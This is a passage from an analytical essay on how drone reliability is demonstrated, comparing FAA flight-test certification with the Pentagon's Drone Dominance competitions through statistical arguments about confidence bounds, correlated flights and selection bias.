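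Suppose the requirement were 1,000 hours without a failure. Passing would show, at 95% confidence, an average of no more than one failure per 334 hours, if the failure rate is constant. For half-hour missions, that is a reliability of at least 99.85%. The example's cargo drones, which are required to be 90% reliable, could not realistically pass, because a drone that is exactly 90% reliable has about a 0.2% chance of completing even 60 missions in a row.

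The Small UAV Coalition, a trade group, asked the FAA not to restart the count of flight hours after a single failure if the maker had found and fixed the cause. The FAA decides case by case how many hours to add, up to a full restart, depending on how much of the drone needs redesigning. Restarts, like retests, weaken the evidence from a clean run, because an unreliable design can eventually pass by chance. A design that fails once every 300 hours would achieve 1,000 clean hours in a row after about 8,100 hours of flying, on average. The cost of that much flying discourages makers from relying on chance, and the reporting rule lets the FAA see the earlier failures. If each repair works, the drone that completes the clean run is also better than the one that failed.

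Another commenter wanted to shorten the test with a predicted reliability analysis. The FAA replied that it did not intend to require analysis. That leaves little room for using simulations and prior evidence to shorten a Bayesian test, although the agency would agree on the exact method with each applicant.

### Three aircraft, and three flights in the heat

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) sets out a flight-test program for meeting the FAA's requirements. The maker has to use at least three aircraft, keep their hardware and software unchanged throughout, and have a company official sign a statement that the aircraft match the design.

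Three aircraft reveal little about how units differ. If one drone in five had a hidden defect, three drones drawn at random would all be free of it 51% of the time. Here, the maker chooses the three. The FAA deals with this by also requiring a production certificate, which covers manufacturing.

ASTM's minimum is also three flights for many extreme conditions, including the highest temperature, the lowest temperature, night, and 105% of the maximum take-off weight. Strong winds need to occur only once. Three successes in three flights show, at 95% confidence, that reliability in that condition is at least 37%. A drone that fails on one night flight in five would pass the night requirement about half the time. These flights can expose a drone that cannot operate in heat or darkness at all, but they are too few to measure how reliably it operates in those conditions.

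The FAA's life limits for parts depend on even fewer units. According to the Federal Register, the agency bases them on the failure-free hours of the test aircraft that has flown the most. If that aircraft reaches 500 hours without a failure, this single result shows, at 95% confidence, only that at least 5% of such aircraft would last as long. The limit is sound if the parts hardly vary, which the maker would have to show in some other way.

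The maker also has to cause failures on purpose. Under ASTM's plan, testers shut down a motor, cut the control link, block satellite navigation and switch off the ground station, each at least once, and the drone has to stay under control and inside its area. If one pilot supervises several drones, testers trigger failures in at least three of them at the same time, and at least one failure must require the pilot's attention. This test comes closest to the problem that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco, when many vehicles requested help at once. But a flaw in a shared model could leave all 20 of a pilot's drones needing help, and the test requires failures in only three.

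The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked the FAA whether a maker would have to demonstrate functions that a successful flight does not use, such as the deployment of an emergency recovery system. The FAA replied that the test only needs to show that such equipment does not interfere with normal flight. For the people below, a parachute that opens reliably may matter more than another hundred uneventful flight hours.

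The route is open only to drones that the FAA considers low-risk. They must fly no higher than 400 feet, keep away from open-air crowds, and have a kinetic energy of at most 25,000 foot-pounds, or about 34 kilojoules. Wing's Hummingbird has about an eighth of that at its top cruising speed. The cargo alone would put a glider carrying 500 kg over the energy limit at 42 km/h. These limits cap the damage one failure can do, which flight tests cannot measure.

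Low-risk drones also need a radio link through which a pilot can intervene. The aerospace company Honeywell asked the FAA to let an automated system rather than the pilot end or reroute a flight. The FAA refused because the pilot is responsible for the aircraft. The 10,000 cargo drones would therefore need pilots who can reroute them, with at least five pilots for each launch of 100 drones.

### Software, design changes and the European view

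EASA also asked the FAA to require a structured development process for critical software. Two other commenters wanted the FAA to require DO-178C, the standard for airliner software. The FAA was willing to accept that standard but not to require it, because it prefers to test the drone as a whole. It asks the maker to verify safety-relevant software by test, record every change, and log defects.

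This approach is convenient for makers of learned components because a trained model can be flight-tested like any other software, even though inspectors can't trace it to written requirements as they can conventional code. However, flight tests reveal only the errors that occur during them, and the criteria do not require anyone to check the training data for missing conditions.

EASA pointed out that a test with many flight hours will limit design changes. Three aircraft flying eight hours a day would take six weeks to accumulate 1,000 hours, and a maker that retrains its model every two weeks would have three newer versions by the end. The FAA answered that the ordinary rules for changing a certified design also apply to drones, and that it was developing procedures for designs certified in this way. Its reply does not settle how much of the old test a retrained model can rely on, which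 Zhao and colleagues try to answer with their two-version calculation.

The paperwork takes much longer than the flying. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), an FAA-funded study, followed several makers through the process for 23 months. The first estimate for the whole certification was 90 days, but after two and a half years only a few companies had reached the main flight test. Reviews of a single document sometimes took more than three months, and some applicants dropped out. During the process, the FAA also changed the basis for the required hours from population density to a "reliability category", which made it hard for makers to budget and plan tests. Wing applied in September 2018, and the final criteria for its drone took effect in February 2024, enough time for a company that redesigns its drone every six months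 to go through ten designs.

European regulators put more weight on the individual operation. Their Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) leads to approval to fly a drone in a particular way, not to a certificate for its design. The operator can lower the initial estimate of the risk to people on the ground through operational measures. EASA asked how this fitted with the FAA's plan to tie test hours to population density. The FAA dropped the plan for a different reason. Population density can misrepresent how many people a drone flies over, since a drone in a dense city may follow a greenway with few people on it, and an industrial area with no residents may be crowded during working hours. The FAA now derives the test from the operating environment that the maker describes, and writes the resulting limits into the flight manual.

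Assessing each operation of the cargo drones would address the harm rate more directly than more test flights would. If 10% of the drones come down somewhere unplanned, the risk to people depends mostly on what lies under the route.

### The rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight

The FAA has also proposed a general rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. It published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress required a final rule within 16 months of that date, by 7 December 2026. When AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* appeared, the FAA had not issued the final rule, which the White House had been reviewing since 10 July.

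Much of the public argument has been about collisions with other aircraft. The proposed rule would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the first-round comments addressed this question, and that the FAA reopened the discussion until February 2026 to hear more about it and about devices that make aircraft electronically visible. Right of way belongs in a safety case because a drone that never fails mechanically can still hit a helicopter it does not detect, but it does not affect how many crates arrive.

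### The Pentagon's competitions

The Drone Dominance Program is a $1.1 billion effort to buy cheap one-way attack drones in four rounds, each ending with a trial called Gauntlet. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the official invitation to companies, describes four stages for the second round:

1. *Application*: each company states in writing that its design meets the minimum requirements.
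2. *Qualifier*: each company brings at least 20 drones, at its own expense, and its own pilots fly them through a series of increasingly difficult tests.
3. *Production test*: the government orders 120 drones from each company that advances. A company that delivers late is disqualified and loses the payment.
4. *Gauntlet II*: soldiers use the drones in realistic scenarios, and each winner receives an order for at least 4,000.

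If all 20 drones succeeded, they would demonstrate at least 86% reliability at 95% confidence. If all 120 succeeded, the figure would be 97.5%. Both figures depend on independent results and on drones drawn at random from production, and neither condition was met. The companies built the drones for the trials and chose which ones to send. Each trial took place at one site within a few weeks, so many flights shared the same weather and radio conditions. The government also encouraged companies to improve their designs between the qualifier and the Gauntlet, so the 20 drones and the 120 may not have been the same product, and the 4,000 may differ from both.

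The soldiers also used some of the 120 drones for training. Harper reports 1,858 flights by 23 designs in Gauntlet II, or about 81 per design. If crews flew in groups of ten and the intraclass correlation was 0.3, those 81 flights would provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. Even if all 81 succeeded, they would demonstrate only 87% reliability. The officials Harper quotes gave the number of flights but not how many succeeded.

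Picking winners from a large field also tends to overstate their reliability. The Defense Department reports that 49 companies entered 79 designs in the qualifier. If every design had a true success rate of 70% and flew 20 times, there would be a 94% chance that at least one succeeded 18 times or more and so appeared at least 90% reliable by luck. A fresh trial of the selected designs corrects this, but officials then pick winners again from the new results, which can bring the bias back.

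The rankings changed a good deal between rounds. XTEND Reality and Swarm Defense Technologies missed the first list of winners but made the second, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Griffon Aerospace made the first list but missed the second. The tasks changed between rounds, and the designs may have too. Luck probably played some part.

The scores also cover more than reliability. Judges considered performance in the field, soldiers' opinions, and how well each company's factory and suppliers kept up, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. This mixture may be more useful than a success rate for choosing a supplier, but a commander cannot tell from it how many of 100 drones will reach their targets.

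### Did the drones improve between rounds?

Officials reported that all 11 designs in the long-distance trial of Gauntlet II reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of drones in Gauntlet I reached 10 km. These figures may not be comparable, because the first counts designs, each of which presumably had several attempts, while the second may count individual drones. A design that reached the distance on only 24% of its flights would have a 94% chance of reaching it at least once in ten attempts. However, the 24% may also count designs, since it is exactly six of the 25 companies invited to Gauntlet I. In that case the improvement is more convincing, although one success in several attempts is still an easy standard to meet.

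The site also changed, from Fort Benning in Georgia for Gauntlet I to Fort Carson in Colorado for Gauntlet II. At Fort Benning, pilots had to fly 10 km to a net, and the pine canopy unexpectedly interfered with the radio links, according to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials* reports that soldiers in the second round had four days to learn each system instead of two hours, but that the plan called for continuous jamming. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much of the difference was due to better drones. The organisers could find out by flying a few drones from the first round alongside the new ones.

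Learned components matter more with each round. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, the programme does not require automatic target recognition or navigation without satellites, but treats both as likely advantages because a drone that can finish its mission alone is less vulnerable when jamming cuts the pilot's link. Jamming is also among the hardest conditions to test, because ranges need permission to transmit powerful signals. The programme's test official, Leo Burkardt, could offer no early solution. The autonomous software may therefore be tested least under jamming, which is when soldiers rely on it most.

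### From the trials to the deliveries

The programme planned to buy 30,000 drones for about $150 million after Gauntlet I, and in June officials described all 30,000 as ordered. By 25 August, the programme's own tracker showed 22,320 ordered and 13,440 delivered (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Only three of the 11 companies had completed their deliveries, though the last deliveries were due four and a half months after the orders. The Pentagon planned to order about 60,000 more drones after Gauntlet II, and invited proposals for the third round on 28 September.

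Roblin blames the delays on a shortage of motors, batteries, sensors and other parts from suppliers that US law allows. A company that runs out of motors may switch to another supplier halfway through an order, and the later drones may be less reliable than those the soldiers flew. The tracker also listed three companies' deliveries as "Pending inspection". Roblin thinks this could mean that inspectors had found problems with components, or merely that the paperwork was slow.

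Drawing a random sample from the deliveries would address both problems. Testing 59 drones from each of the 11 companies would be enough to support a 5% limit on each company's defect rate. The tests would use up 649 drones, about 3% of those ordered by August, at a cost of $3.2 million at $5,000 each.

Burkardt defends moving quickly on the grounds that battlefield requirements change about every 45 days. He says the programme was "happy to get the 60 percent solution" and work out the rest later. A buyer who holds a competition every six months can drop a poor design at the next one, which protects the buyer in much the same way as the switching rules for a series of lots. This protection is weaker when a single round leads to orders for 60,000 drones, because soldiers may have to use up a bad batch before the next competition produces a replacement.

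### Which assumptions each regime checks

| Assumption | FAA flight test | Drone Dominance, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Test units resemble later ones | Company official vouches for at least three aircraft; production certificate required | 120 drones built on a tight schedule; company chooses them |
| Test conditions resemble use | Representative routes plus worst combinations; flight manual sets limits | Soldiers fly combat scenarios, some at night or under jamming |
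| Flights are independent | Hours count in full, however the flights are grouped | One site and a few weeks per trial |
| Software stays the same | Fixed during the test; later changes follow certification rules | Companies may change it between stages |
| Reliability is high enough | No failures allowed; hours not in the published criteria | Minimum performance to enter, then a ranking |

The FAA checks more of these assumptions than the Pentagon does, partly because it protects people who never agreed to the risk, while the Pentagon mostly risks its own money and missions. Neither handles the independence assumption well, which is the most serious gap for a fleet that shares one model.

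The effect can be large even in a long test. Suppose three aircraft fly a total of 1,000 hours without a failure over 42 days at one site. If all 2,000 half-hour flights were independent, they would demonstrate 99.85% reliability. But the vision model has been tested in only 42 days of conditions, and a cautious tester who counts each day as one trial can claim only 93%. The truth is probably in between, since light and wind change during a day, and motors and batteries fail more or less independently. Flying each aircraft at a separate site, far from the others, would give up to 126 sets of conditions in the same six weeks and raise the cautious figure to almost 98%, with no extra flight hours.
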